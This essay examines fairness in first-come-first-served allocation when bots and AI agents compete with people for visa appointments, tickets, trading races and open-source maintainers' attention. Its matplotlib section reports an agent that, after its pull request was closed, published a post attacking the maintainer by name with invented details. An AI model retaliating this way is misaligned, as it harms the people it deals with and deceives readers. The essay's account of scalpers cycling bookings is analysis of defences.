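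On their view, cutting in line is still wrong once a reasonably just queue exists. The people in it hold back so that they can all be served with less trouble, and someone who cuts in benefits from their restraint without showing any.

That argument is no reason to condemn a fast bot. Software that books an appointment a millisecond after it appears has followed the rule and got there first, without cutting in front of anyone. Any complaint has to be about whether the service should have chosen that rule.

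John and Millum think a service often has good reasons to choose first come, first served. It is easy to run. For example, a hospital can give an intensive-care bed to the first eligible patient without finding out who else will need one that week. The rule also doesn't require anyone to judge people's worth, so a dermatologist who follows it can't put a friend ahead of other patients.

The rule also spreads waiting evenly. In one of their examples, two patients a day begin to need an organ and one organ a day becomes available. If the first six patients receive organs in order, they wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third organ goes instead to a patient who joined the list that morning, and the patient who joined the day before takes the newcomer's later place, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3 days. The average is 1.5 days either way, but the waits are more unequal after the swap,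 with squared differences from the average adding up to 9.5 instead of 5.5.

Order of arrival can give people equal chances. If organisers put tea outside a meeting room and have no idea who will come out first, then from their point of view everyone has the same chance of getting it first.

### What speed does to these reasons

The clearest loss when one side is faster is that applicants no longer have equal chances. John and Millum reject a rule that always favours the person whose name comes first in the alphabet, because Andrea would beat Bathsheba every time. An online booking system has the same fault if one applicant has faster software than the rest, since the organisers can predict the winner. Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, had already found a weakness in the refreshments example, because a clever guest can sit by the door. That guest gains a few seconds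 once, while a bot gains them at every meeting.

Waiting also stops being a sign of need when an agent does it. John and Millum give the example of the keenest football fans, who camp outside the box office for days. Sending an agent to wait doesn't show that keenness, whether the line is for football tickets or a public hearing.

The argument about equal waits still partly holds. It depends on each day of waiting being equally bad for everyone on the list. That can be roughly true of two patients who need the same operation, even if an agent signed one of them up. It is less true at a counter where one person has to stand in line while another has software wait for them.

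First come, first served is still cheap to run online, which probably explains why so many booking sites use it. But a physical queue has another practical advantage that disappears online. People at a carnival can see how long the line for a ride is and decide whether to join. Someone who logs in at midnight and finds every appointment gone had no way to see beforehand how many others were waiting.

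Speed matters only when several parties want the resource at nearly the same moment, so order of arrival can still work where there are agents. A woman who joined a housing list on Monday is ahead of an agent that joined on Tuesday, however fast the agent is. But when an office releases a month of appointments at once, milliseconds decide who gets them. Releasing them at secret times makes things worse, as with the clinic's cancelled appointments.

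A service could also change when it counts someone as having arrived. John and Millum point out that the "first" patient for an intensive-care bed might be the first to fall ill, to reach the hospital or to get a diagnosis, and argue that whoever allocates the beds should pick the starting point with the best results. A booking site might reserve a slot when someone opens the form rather than when they submit it. A person who spends 40 seconds typing would no longer lose to an agent that started 39 seconds later. But an agent would still win whenever both were waiting for the form to appear.

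Long before this, other philosophers objected to queues because wealthier and better-educated people find out about them sooner. John and Millum reply that services can often correct for this, for example by giving extra support to patients who struggle with medical information. The equivalent remedy here would be to give everyone access to an agent, but the fastest agents would still get the appointments, and users would have a reason to pay for more speed.

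### How scalpers take free appointments

Bots have already won this race at many public offices. In 2014, large numbers of Syrian refugees in Beirut were applying for German visas, to join relatives or to study. Staff at German consulates noticed that appointments vanished almost as soon as they appeared online, and yet many of the people who had supposedly booked them never came. Scalpers, who buy or book things only to resell them, were charging up to $500 for an appointment that was officially free. Germany's Foreign Office asked economists for help, and Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, explain how the scalpers got around the identity checks:

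1. The scalper's software watches the website and books every open slot under an invented name.
2. When the scalper finds a customer, the software cancels one of these bookings, and the slot reappears on the website.
3. The software books it again at once, this time under the customer's real name, which will match the customer's passport at the consulate.

Slots that the scalper can't sell go to waste, which accounts for the missing applicants.

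Preventing step 3 would not be enough. If the scalper can always book every slot first, applicants have to hand over their names beforehand, and the scalper can then book for them without cancelling anything. The Foreign Office delayed the reappearance of cancelled slots, added more slots, moved some of the work to private companies and gave out some appointments by email. Scalpers remained active, according to Hakimov and colleagues. In 2019, California passed a law against reselling appointments for driving licences. *Allocation of online appointments* (Hagenbach and Kübler, 2021) reports that this didn't stop the trade, because the resellers said they were merely offering drivers a service.

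Charging fees also has limited effect. If applicants get a deposit back only when they turn up, a scalper loses the deposit on each unsold slot, but one who controls every slot can raise the price to cover the loss.

### Collecting requests and drawing lots

Hakimov and colleagues propose that offices allocate appointments in batches instead of instantly. The website collects requests for a fixed period, such as a day, and accepts one per identity. When the period ends, a computer gives everyone a slot if there are enough, and otherwise draws lots. A cancelled appointment goes into the next period's draw instead of straight back onto the website.

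A request that arrives in the first millisecond now has the same chance in the draw as one that arrives nine hours later. A scalper can still enter thousands of invented names, but can't transfer a fake name's winning entry to a customer, and the fake entries compete with those of the scalper's own customers. The best a scalper can do for paying customers is to enter each of them once, which they could do themselves for free.

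Stopping scalpers requires both drawing lots and checking names. If a system keeps instant booking and only bans name changes, applicants still have to go through whoever books fastest. If it draws lots but doesn't check names, a scalper can flood the draw with entries and sell the winning places. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) therefore warns that the method probably won't work for concerts or major sports events, where checking everyone's identity at the door is too burdensome.

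The economists tested the idea on 240 people in a laboratory in Berlin. Each group had one scalper and five appointment seekers, and either three or all five of the seekers were active in a given round. There were always four appointments. An appointment was worth between 50 and 100 points to each seeker, and only the seeker knew the exact value. The scalper could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Every group played five rounds under each combination of booking system and demand, then repeated them all. The table gives the results from the repeat, when everyone had some experience.

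| Booking system | Active seekers | Scalpers who entered | Scalper's average profit per round | Seeker's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5 | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| Instant | 3 | 47% | −20.3 | 55 |
| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

The profit figures include scalpers who stayed out, with their profit set to zero. Payoffs in the rounds with five seekers are scaled up because at most four of the five could get an appointment.

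Scalpers made money only when booking was instant and there were more seekers than slots. Yet nearly half of them entered even when four appointments were available for three seekers, and those who entered usually booked all four. A bot can therefore create a shortage even when there are enough appointments for everyone.

Some scalpers took time to learn that batching had made scalping unprofitable. Of the 40 scalpers, 29 entered the first batch round with five seekers, but only 6 entered the last. Across all such rounds, scalpers entered 137 times and made a profit twice, of 15 points each time. The seekers didn't behave quite as the theory predicted either. With instant booking and high demand, they refused to buy in 24% of the cases where the price was below what the appointment was worth to them. They may have been punishing the scalper, or hoping that a slot would be left over.

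But drawing lots can give appointments to people who value them less. A scalper sells to whoever will pay most, so the appointments tend to go to the people who value them most, at least if everyone has similar amounts of money. Given how the experiment assigned values, the four seekers with the highest values would gain about 79 points each on average from an appointment, and four chosen at random would gain 75. The seekers lost a few points this way but saved far more by not paying a scalper, which partly masks the loss in their payoffs. In real life, the highest bidder for a visa appointment may just be richer, and then even that small loss is doubtful.

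The groups always used instant booking before batching, so the scalpers may have entered the early batch rounds partly out of habit, which would make batching look worse than it is. The greater uncertainty is about motive. Scalpers in the laboratory wanted only points, but someone who wanted to shut down a visa office could still flood a draw at a loss.

### One hundred appointments

In a larger example, an office has 100 appointments, 300 people each want one, and a scalper's bot is ready to submit 1,000 entries under invented names.

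| How the office allocates slots | Bot gets | The 300 people get | Each person's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant booking | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Lottery open to any entry | About 77 | About 23 | 7.7% |
| Lottery with one entry per verified person | 0 | 100 | 33.3% |

With instant booking, the bot finishes before any person has typed a surname. The open lottery removes the advantage of speed, but the bot still benefits from submitting more entries. It holds 1,000 of the 1,300 entries for 100 places, and each entry has a 1 in 13 chance.

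Rejecting duplicates doesn't solve this, because the 1,000 invented names are all different. Hagenbach and Kübler note that most booking systems can detect a repeated identity but can't tell whether an identity is genuine. If the office also stops names from being changed, the scalper can't sell the 77 places, but those appointments may still go unused. To give everyone a one-in-three chance, the office has to check identities when people enter the draw, not only when they arrive.

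AI agents cause a different problem, which can arise without a scalper. Suppose there is no scalper's bot, but 100 of the 300 people each have an agent that books one appointment in its user's own name. With instant booking, those 100 people get all the appointments and the other 200 get none, although nobody has lied, resold a place or taken more than one. In the verified lottery, all 300 have a one-in-three chance. The office doesn't have to work out which requests came from software, which many websites fail to do, because using software doesn't change anyone's chances.

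An agent would keep one small advantage in the lottery because it would enter every draw. If the odds stayed at one in three for three draws, someone whose agent entered all three would have a 70% chance of getting an appointment, compared with 33% for someone who remembered to enter only one. The office could fix this by automatically carrying unsuccessful entries over to the next draw. Hakimov and colleagues also suggest rewarding patience by giving applicants one lottery ticket for each period they have waited.

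Hagenbach and Kübler apply the method to France, where foreign residents need an appointment at a government office called a prefecture to obtain or renew a residence permit. Bots have been taking these appointments too, and residents without a permit risk deportation. They think a one-week collection period might suit this case because people would have time to log in and would still learn the result fairly soon. Applicants who can't come on certain days could rank the available slots. The computer would draw names in random order and give each person their highest choice among the slots still open.

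A draw would also give applicants a record of having tried. Some people in France have had to ask a court to order an appointment, which requires proof that they tried to book one over several weeks. With instant booking, they may have only a series of failed logins. The prefecture would also learn how many people want appointments. Hagenbach and Kübler warn that officials could misuse this information to sort applicants before the draw.

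A lottery causes delay, because replies have to be collected before the draw. If a patient cancels a clinic appointment for this afternoon, the clinic can't wait a week to fill it. It could collect replies for half an hour, but that would exclude patients who were driving or teaching a class, while every agent would reply in time. The shorter the collection period, the more a lottery favors those who can reply quickly, as first come, first served does.

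### Draws, queues and waiting lists

A lottery isn't always the fairest substitute for a race. Hersch and Rowe distinguish scarcity, where some people will never get the good, from what they call a bottleneck, where everyone will get it but not at once. The US National Park Service allows 503 private rafting trips a year through the Grand Canyon and received more than 20,000 applications in 2015. Most applicants in a queue that long would wait for nothing, so it is better to give them equal chances. At a supermarket, everyone eventually reaches the till, so only the waiting has to be shared out.

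Repeated lotteries distribute waiting time unfairly. If each person has a one-in-three chance of winning each draw, about one in 58 would lose ten draws in a row, while some newcomers would win on their first try. If an office has enough appointments for everyone over a few months, a waiting list of verified people is fairer. It also defeats scalpers, because a cancelled place goes to the next person on the list rather than to the fastest bot.

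Waiting lists encourage people to sign up before they need a place, and agents could make this much worse. Hakimov and colleagues mention the list for rental apartments in Stockholm, where the wait has reached 20 years and parents sign up newborn babies. Joining a list just in case takes some effort today, but an agent could put its user on every list in the country within an afternoon. Waiting time would then measure little more than how early somebody had switched the agent on. Asking people to confirm every month that they still want a place would not help much, since the agent could do that too. Limiting how many lists each person may join would work better, but only if the organisations running the lists shared information.

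### Speed races between machines

Stock exchanges show what happens when everyone has fast software. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, and those at the same price in order of arrival. Suppose a trader is offering to sell a share for £10 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.05. The trader rushes to cancel the offer, and other firms rush to accept it. They have all seen the same news, so the five pence a share goes to whoever's message the exchange handles first.

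Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market. They propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which all trades happen at one price. The trader in the example would usually have time to withdraw the offer. If not, the firms that wanted the share would gain nothing by ordering first within the interval and would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.05.

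Ordinary market data leave out the firms that lose a race, so nobody knew how much money was at stake overall. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including the failed ones. The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of the trading volume in these stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets and that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

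Two of their findings weaken the case for order of arrival even among machines. Six firms won 82% of the races, so the chances of winning were far from equal. And in about 4% of races, the winning message arrived after the first losing one because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. At this speed, the exchange was occasionally running a sort of lottery, open only to firms that had paid for very fast equipment.

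Theory favors batch auctions more clearly than the evidence does. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* notes that most observers think continuous trading gives more accurate prices and a smaller gap between buying and selling prices. Taiwan's stock exchange, the largest that still traded in batches, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that after a switch of this kind, traders who post offers lost substantially more to others picking those offers off, as Budish and colleagues would predict, but a fall in other trading costs partly offset the increase.

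Collecting orders for a tenth of a second before each auction is enough for a stock exchange because every competitor is a machine. It would not help a person booking a visa appointment, because hundreds of auctions would close while they were still typing. The collection period has to be long enough for the slowest party the service wants to treat fairly, which usually means hours or days for people with jobs and children.

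The faster side can also win when no rule rewards speed. In a simulated marketplace that Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A restaurant owner who replies by hand could lose to a worse restaurant that uses an agent. Here too, the remedy is to collect offers for a while before choosing, which the customer's own agent could do.

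### What the BOTS Act covers

The main US law against ticket bots, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, makes it illegal to circumvent a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its posted rules on the order of purchase. It also bans reselling tickets that the reseller knew, or should have known, were obtained that way. Buying quickly doesn't by itself break the law. The Act covers concerts, sports, theatre and similar public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, but not visa interviews or driving tests.

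A buyer can violate the BOTS Act without using a bot. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law together with the states, sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to get around per-buyer ticket limits. The company denied using bots. The following month, the commission and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed those limits.

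An agent that buys one ticket for its user, within the limit and through the normal checkout, therefore doesn't seem to break this law, however fast it is. It might if it skipped an online waiting room or defeated a test meant to keep software out, because the seller may use those controls to protect the order of purchase. Buying only one ticket would be no defence, since the law forbids circumventing the controls as well as exceeding the limit. The law is less clear if an agent solves such a test as a person would. The seller could argue that the test exists to keep software out, and the user could reply that the agent passed the test rather than bypassing it.

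A seller's terms of use may forbid agents, but the BOTS Act doesn't require sellers to forbid them. If 10,000 fans each sent an agent for one ticket and the seller permitted it, the agents could lawfully buy out a concert before anyone else had chosen a seat. A seller who wanted to prevent that could hold a draw among verified buyers and put the winners' names on the tickets, if the venue agreed to check names at the door.

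## Human attention as the contested resource

A person who reviews code or security reports has to read each submission to find out whether it was worth their time, so even a report they reject may take an afternoon. By contrast, a server uses almost no resources to refuse a request, and a computer can draw 100 names from 10,000 entries without reading any of them.

GitHub is a website where programmers share code, much of it open source, meaning that anyone may use it and suggest changes. Writing a change used to take effort, which limited the number of submissions. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes that effort as a natural, if imperfect, filter. Agents have largely removed it. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* quotes Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open source programs: "the cost to create has dropped, but the cost to review has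 not." Someone can now spend ten seconds instructing an agent to write a change that takes a stranger an hour to review. In GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, one maintainer asks how much time they owe to a submission that its sender spent no time on.

Recruiting more reviewers leaves a project with less attention at first, because experienced reviewers have to train the new ones. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations. In his blog post *The pressure* (2026), he considers what help his overloaded team would like and says it is already a little late for help in the short term.

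### A task meant for a beginner

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code through a pull request, which a volunteer maintainer reviews and merges or closes. By early 2026, coding agents were producing so many poor pull requests that matplotlib required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts.

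In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request to speed up part of the library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. According to the agent's write-up, *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), it had used a script to replace a function in 52 places across 20 files. The project's automatic tests failed almost immediately because the script did not account for differences in the shape of the data.

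The agent had chosen a task labelled "good first issue", which matplotlib keeps for people new to open source. Shambaugh closed the pull request. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him by name of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised in *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, conceding that maintainers have good reasons for setting limits and that it should have asked for clarification.

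Nobody knows for certain how much a person directed this. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent.

In *agentic smack down*, Fuqua quotes the agent's argument: "Judge the code, not the coder." That complaint was unfair, because the project wanted more than code from this task. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself, and he spent longer measuring it and writing it up than the change would have taken, so that a beginner could learn on a small but real task with someone to help. The agent was competing for a person's chance to learn, and that chance is gone once anyone completes the task.

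Agents could claim all of the tasks available to beginners. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* says that contributors claim a task by opening a pull request, and it asks others to check for one before they start. A beginner who needs two evenings to understand the code could find that an agent had claimed the task minutes after it appeared.

The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged anyone's version. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would then have wasted their time too. Another replied that a person could have learned from the feedback. That is true, but a beginner whose first contribution is rejected may not come back. The maintainers would have done better to decide whether the speed-up was worth merging before offering the task.

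This argument for excluding agents applies only to tasks that a project sets aside for learning, not to urgent work such as fixing a crash. The more familiar argument, that agents take up reviewers' time, applies to all other tasks. In this case, refusing the agent took far more time than reviewing its code would have, because Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply.

### Too many good reports

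Curl had trouble first with bad vulnerability reports and later with good ones. In 2019 it began paying people who reported vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could exploit, and it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), more than 15% of reports used to identify real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. The team therefore had to read more than twenty reports to find one, up from six or seven. Stenberg blamed AI, but also thought people were doing worse work and many reporters cared more about finding holes than about helping. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

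Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of correct reports had recovered to 15% or 16% by April. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Since the share correct had also at least tripled, the team had roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. By May it was receiving more than one report a day, most long and detailed.

Ending the payments may have discouraged people who were guessing, but AI tools were also improving quickly in the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Reports kept increasing after the payments stopped, so the payments can't explain the growth.

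In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers rested and caught up on some of the waiting pull requests, as Stenberg describes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The security reports had evidently been delaying contributors who had nothing to do with them. When reporting reopened in August, the team feared a month's worth of reports would arrive at once, but only seven came in the first week, about the usual rate, according to Stenberg's weekly update of August 8. Some people who would have reported in July may have lost interest, which suggests that a delay can reduce demand as well as postpone it.

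The relief was temporary. Since October 26, the curl project has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg admits on his blog that each report still takes as much work and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit a fault.

In November, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Curl had asked to join the service. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says he passed the reports to his team over several days to soften the impact. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and another was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 reports identified real problems, though no user had ever run into most of them.

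Putting all such reports last could delay the discovery of serious flaws. In September the same service had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, a fault that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Giving priority to reports from people would also be hard at curl, because every report the project had received in the months before November involved AI to some extent. The team would have to separate people who used AI from agents working alone, and may not be able to tell them apart from the text of a report.

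### Twenty reviews a week

Suppose a maintainer can do 20 reviews a week and receives 15 submissions from people and 60 from agents. If the maintainer picks at random, each submission has a 20 in 75 chance of being reviewed. On average, people get 4 of the reviews and agents get 16.

| How the maintainer chooses | People's submissions reviewed | Agents' submissions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 of 15 | 16 of 60 |
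| People first | 15 of 15 | 5 of 60 |

If agents doubled their submissions, choosing submissions at random would give people about 2 reviews, while putting people first would still give them 15. Reviewing in order of arrival would be worse than either in the long run. The backlog would grow by 55 submissions a week, so after ten weeks a new submission would wait more than six months.

Reviewing people's submissions first also gets the project better code only if people send better work than agents. Danjou cites one programmer's estimate that only 1 in 10 AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If that is right, and half of people's submissions are worth merging, reviewing submissions at random yields 3.6 good changes a week and reviewing people's first yields 8. If agents improved until 70% of their submissions were worth merging, random review would yield 13.2 and reviewing people's first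 would yield 11. The project might still benefit from putting people first, because some of the people whose work it reviews will become reviewers themselves.

The maintainer also has to find out which submissions came from people. If a review takes half an hour, 20 reviews take ten hours. Sorting the 75 submissions at two minutes each takes two and a half hours, as long as five reviews. The remaining time is enough to review the 15 people's submissions but none of the agents'. Sorting by hand can use up much of the attention that a priority rule is supposed to save.

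### When an agent needs its own user

MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent very little attention. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". This saved the operator time, but the maintainers had to spend that time instead. If the agent had been required to ask before publishing anything about a named person, the operator could have read the post and stopped it in a few minutes.

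An agent that asks its user about everything soon uses up the user's day. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one operator can manage by comparing how long a robot can work unattended with how long the operator must then spend on it. If an agent works alone for 45 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of its user's time, the user can keep four agents going, because each takes a quarter of the user's time. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, applies the same idea to coding agents. He thinks most programmers can properly review the work of only a few agents at a time, though he bases this on his own experience as an engineer, not on measurement.

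Four agents is the limit if they take perfect turns. In practice, two will often need the user at once, and one will have to wait. The table assumes that the 45 minutes and the 15 minutes are averages, and that actual times vary as the server's requests did, with many short times and a few long ones.

| Agents running | Tasks finished per hour | Average wait for the user | User's time taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
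| 1 | 1.0 | None | 25% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4 minutes | 47% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 16 minutes | 79% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1 hour | 99% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4 hours | 100% |

Going from 4 agents to 8 adds less than one finished task an hour and leaves the user with no free time. A colleague with a question must then interrupt a review or wait behind the agents. Going from 8 to 20 only adds waiting. The real limit is probably lower, because the table leaves out the time a user needs to remember what each agent was doing. If that took another 5 minutes per task, nobody could finish more than 3 tasks an hour, however many agents they ran.

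Osmani therefore recommends running no more agents than the user can review, and checking finished work in batches. He also suggests that agents use tests or screenshots to show that the routine parts of their work are correct, so that the user can concentrate on the parts that need judgment.

Batching works better for finished work than for questions. Short jobs should usually go first, so a user should answer an agent's one-minute question before starting a 30-minute review. The wait for an answer matters less if the agent can start on something else after asking, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* recommends, but the agent will then produce more work for the same user to check.

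Requests for approval are especially easy to grant without reading. Judging 100 requests a day at two minutes each takes more than three hours. A user without that much time will start approving requests without reading them, and the requests will no longer give anyone control over the agent. Osmani describes a similar "cognitive surrender" among programmers who accept an agent's code because they have no attention left to form an opinion of it. An agent would use its user's attention better if it asked only about risky or hard-to-undo actions, such as deleting files, spending money or publishing under its own name.

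### Limits on submissions

Projects can also restrict submissions before anyone has to read them. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from approved collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). That saves the most time, but it excludes every newcomer. In June, GitHub added a more selective setting that lets projects cap how many pull requests an outside contributor has open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Pull requests from an agent count toward its user's limit.

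In the worked example, suppose that 12 users run the agents behind the 60 submissions and that each of the 15 people sends one. A cap of one submission each leaves 27 in the first week. Even if the maintainer chooses at random, the 15 people get about 11 reviews instead of 4, and nobody has to work out who used AI.

The cap limits how many pull requests are open at once, though, not how many arrive. As soon as a maintainer closes a bad one, its sender can open another, and an operator with 12 accounts can have 12 open. The cap also holds back a careful contributor with five good fixes. Projects can exempt people they trust. But in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, a discussion among maintainers of the mapping software GRASS, Choinière (2026) had left the exemption list empty, partly in case someone hijacked a trusted account.

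GitHub plans to make exemptions automatic. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* suggests using signs of reputation such as a previously merged pull request, the age of the account or membership of an organisation. Reputation saves attention because a maintainer judges someone once and relies on that judgment later. But it favours established contributors over beginners, for whom matplotlib reserves its easy tasks. An agent can also earn a reputation with small, safe changes, or its operator can wait for the account to age. HackerOne, the website through which curl collected reports, already scored reporters' reputations, but Stenberg found the system insufficient. Most of curl's reporters had never sent it anything before.

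### Disclosure and filtering

Matplotlib asks contributors to disclose whether and how they used AI. Reviewers can use the disclosure to decide how to read a submission, and it takes an honest contributor one sentence to write. But if disclosure leads to rejection, it mainly penalizes honest contributors. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, but an operator who wanted to get code accepted could leave that out. Reviewers might still guess, and Willison (2026) thought that the agent's code was clearly AI-generated. But reviewers can also guess wrong, and a person who writes in a stiff or formulaic way may lose a review as a result. At curl, the team would learn nothing from a yes-or-no disclosure because every report involves AI.

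Automatic tests can reject some bad work before a person sees it. Stenberg said that curl's maintainers spent no time on a pull request until it had passed about 200 automatic checks, and he thought this was why pull requests had caused the project less trouble than security reports. Tests can show that code runs, but they can't easily show whether a claimed vulnerability matters.

Another AI system could try to make that judgment. Suppose 5 of 100 reports are real, and a filter removes 90% of the false ones but also 10% of the real ones. A maintainer would then read about 14 reports instead of 100. For a program as widely used as curl, one lost real report could matter more than all the hours saved. Reporters would also learn to write whatever gets past the filter.

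A filter of this kind would have helped curl much more in 2025 than it would now. When 41 of 45 reports identify real problems, removing the false ones hardly shortens the list. The filter would have to pick out the important reports instead. Anthropic's system did this badly, calling all 45 vulnerabilities when the maintainers agreed about only five. Stenberg thinks AI tools are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, but says human reporters are too.

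### Charging for attention

Senders could also pay for the attention they use. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed a version for email in which a stranger puts up a deposit, and the recipient can keep it if the message wasn't worth reading. Unlike a fee, a deposit costs careful senders less than careless ones.

Curl's old bounty can be used to work out how large a deposit would have to be. It paid an average of about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability. If B is the bounty, D the deposit and p the chance that a report is right, the reporter's expected gain is

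pB − (1 − p)D

minus the cost of writing the report, which is close to zero with an agent. Without a deposit, a reporter who is right 5% of the time can expect about $57 per report, so it pays to send as many as possible. With a $70 deposit, that reporter would lose about $9 per report, while one who is right 15% of the time would still gain about $113.

The deposit works only because there is a bounty. Without one, even a volunteer who is right 90% of the time would lose an average of $7 per report. Curl's maintainers would also have to decide what to do with the deposit when a report describes an ordinary bug, as about 43% of reports did earlier in 2026, and they might benefit from keeping the money.

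Stenberg rejected a plain entry fee, at least for now. He argued that international payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A student in a poor country might not be able to risk $70, while an AI company could pay it thousands of times. Curl does sell some attention, since customers with support contracts could still report problems in July. Stenberg thought worried companies might buy contracts for the same access, but none did.

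### People who need an agent to write

Recipients can also require effort from senders. In a guide to good vulnerability reports, Stenberg asks for a program that reproduces the fault, a suggested fix and a short opening paragraph written by a human. He reasons that reporters who can't explain a fault in a few sentences don't yet understand it well enough to report it. This shifts work from the reader back to the sender, though an agent can now do most of that work, apart from the opening paragraph.

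Some people can't write that paragraph without help. Matplotlib lets contributors use AI to translate or proofread their comments if they stay as close as possible to their own wording. This helps a programmer in Brazil who writes poor English, but not a programmer with a severe motor impairment who understands the code and relies on an agent to type and post for her. Matplotlib's rules forbid agents to open pull requests or comment, and make no exception for her.

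An explicit exception for disabled contributors would require her to tell strangers about her disability. The project could instead return to its original requirement that contributors understand their changes and can show that they do, and let her answer questions through her agent. But a maintainer couldn't easily tell her answers from the agent's. The surest way to find out would be to talk to her, which would take more of the maintainer's time than reading her code.

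## When an agent should go first, and what constant yielding costs

A software project that rejects every agent also excludes programmers who can't type without one. A rule that robots must always give way could similarly exclude people who rely on a robot to get around. In the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025), Bern Grush describes the default rule, under which robots give priority to people except when crossing a road as pedestrians. He calls it "inadequate" for the variety of robots now appearing in public places. His examples are a robot rushing medical supplies to a cardiac patient, an automated wheelchair whose passenger can't steer it, a robot guiding a blind pedestrian, and a police robot on its way to an incident.

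### Wheelchairs, guide robots and medicine

The wheelchair needs no exemption from a people-first rule, because its passenger is a person in the queue like anyone else. It would lose its place only if the rule depended on who or what was steering. Texas already counts a person in a powered wheelchair as a pedestrian, and that person needs to get through the door just as much when a computer steers. Once the passenger gets out, the empty chair is an ordinary robot, and any claim it has derives from whoever is waiting for it at the next gate.

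A guide robot is a harder case because it and its user are separate bodies. In Florida and New Hampshire, cargo robots that follow their owners must give way to everyone on foot. If a guide robot had to do the same, it and its user would have to stop for each passer-by in a busy station, and the user might not know why. The law could avoid this by treating the two as one pedestrian. Grush similarly proposes giving automated wheelchairs and guide robots the same rights as the wheelchairs and guide dogs people use now.

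When a robot delivering medicine yields to people on its way, it delays a patient who is somewhere else. Suppose it has to travel 600 metres at 1.5 metres a second, which takes just under seven minutes without stops. If it stops for 30 people and loses eight seconds each time, it arrives four minutes late, and that delay can determine whether a cardiac patient lives. If the 30 people had stepped aside instead, they might have lost two seconds each, or one minute in total.

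By that arithmetic, a robot carrying a hamburger should go first too, since yielding would delay its customer four minutes to save everyone else one. But the people on the street don't share the burden equally. If 60 delivery robots an hour used the sidewalk and all of them went first, a woman handing out leaflets there would have to step aside 480 times in an eight-hour shift. It is reasonable to ask her to step aside for the rare robot carrying heart medicine.

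Grush also asks whether a medical robot should pass very close to a pedestrian if a detour would cause a critical delay. As a rule, it shouldn't, because it could knock the person over and injure them badly enough to need an ambulance. A right to go first saves time because people stop briefly to let the robot pass, and the robot can have that right without being allowed to go faster or come closer than other robots.

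### A drone's right of way over a pilot

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a much broader exception to the rule that machines give way. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft and stay within sight of their operators unless the FAA grants a waiver. The proposed regulations, called Part 108, would cover drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. These drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds and would deliver packages, spray crops and survey land, mostly below 400 feet.

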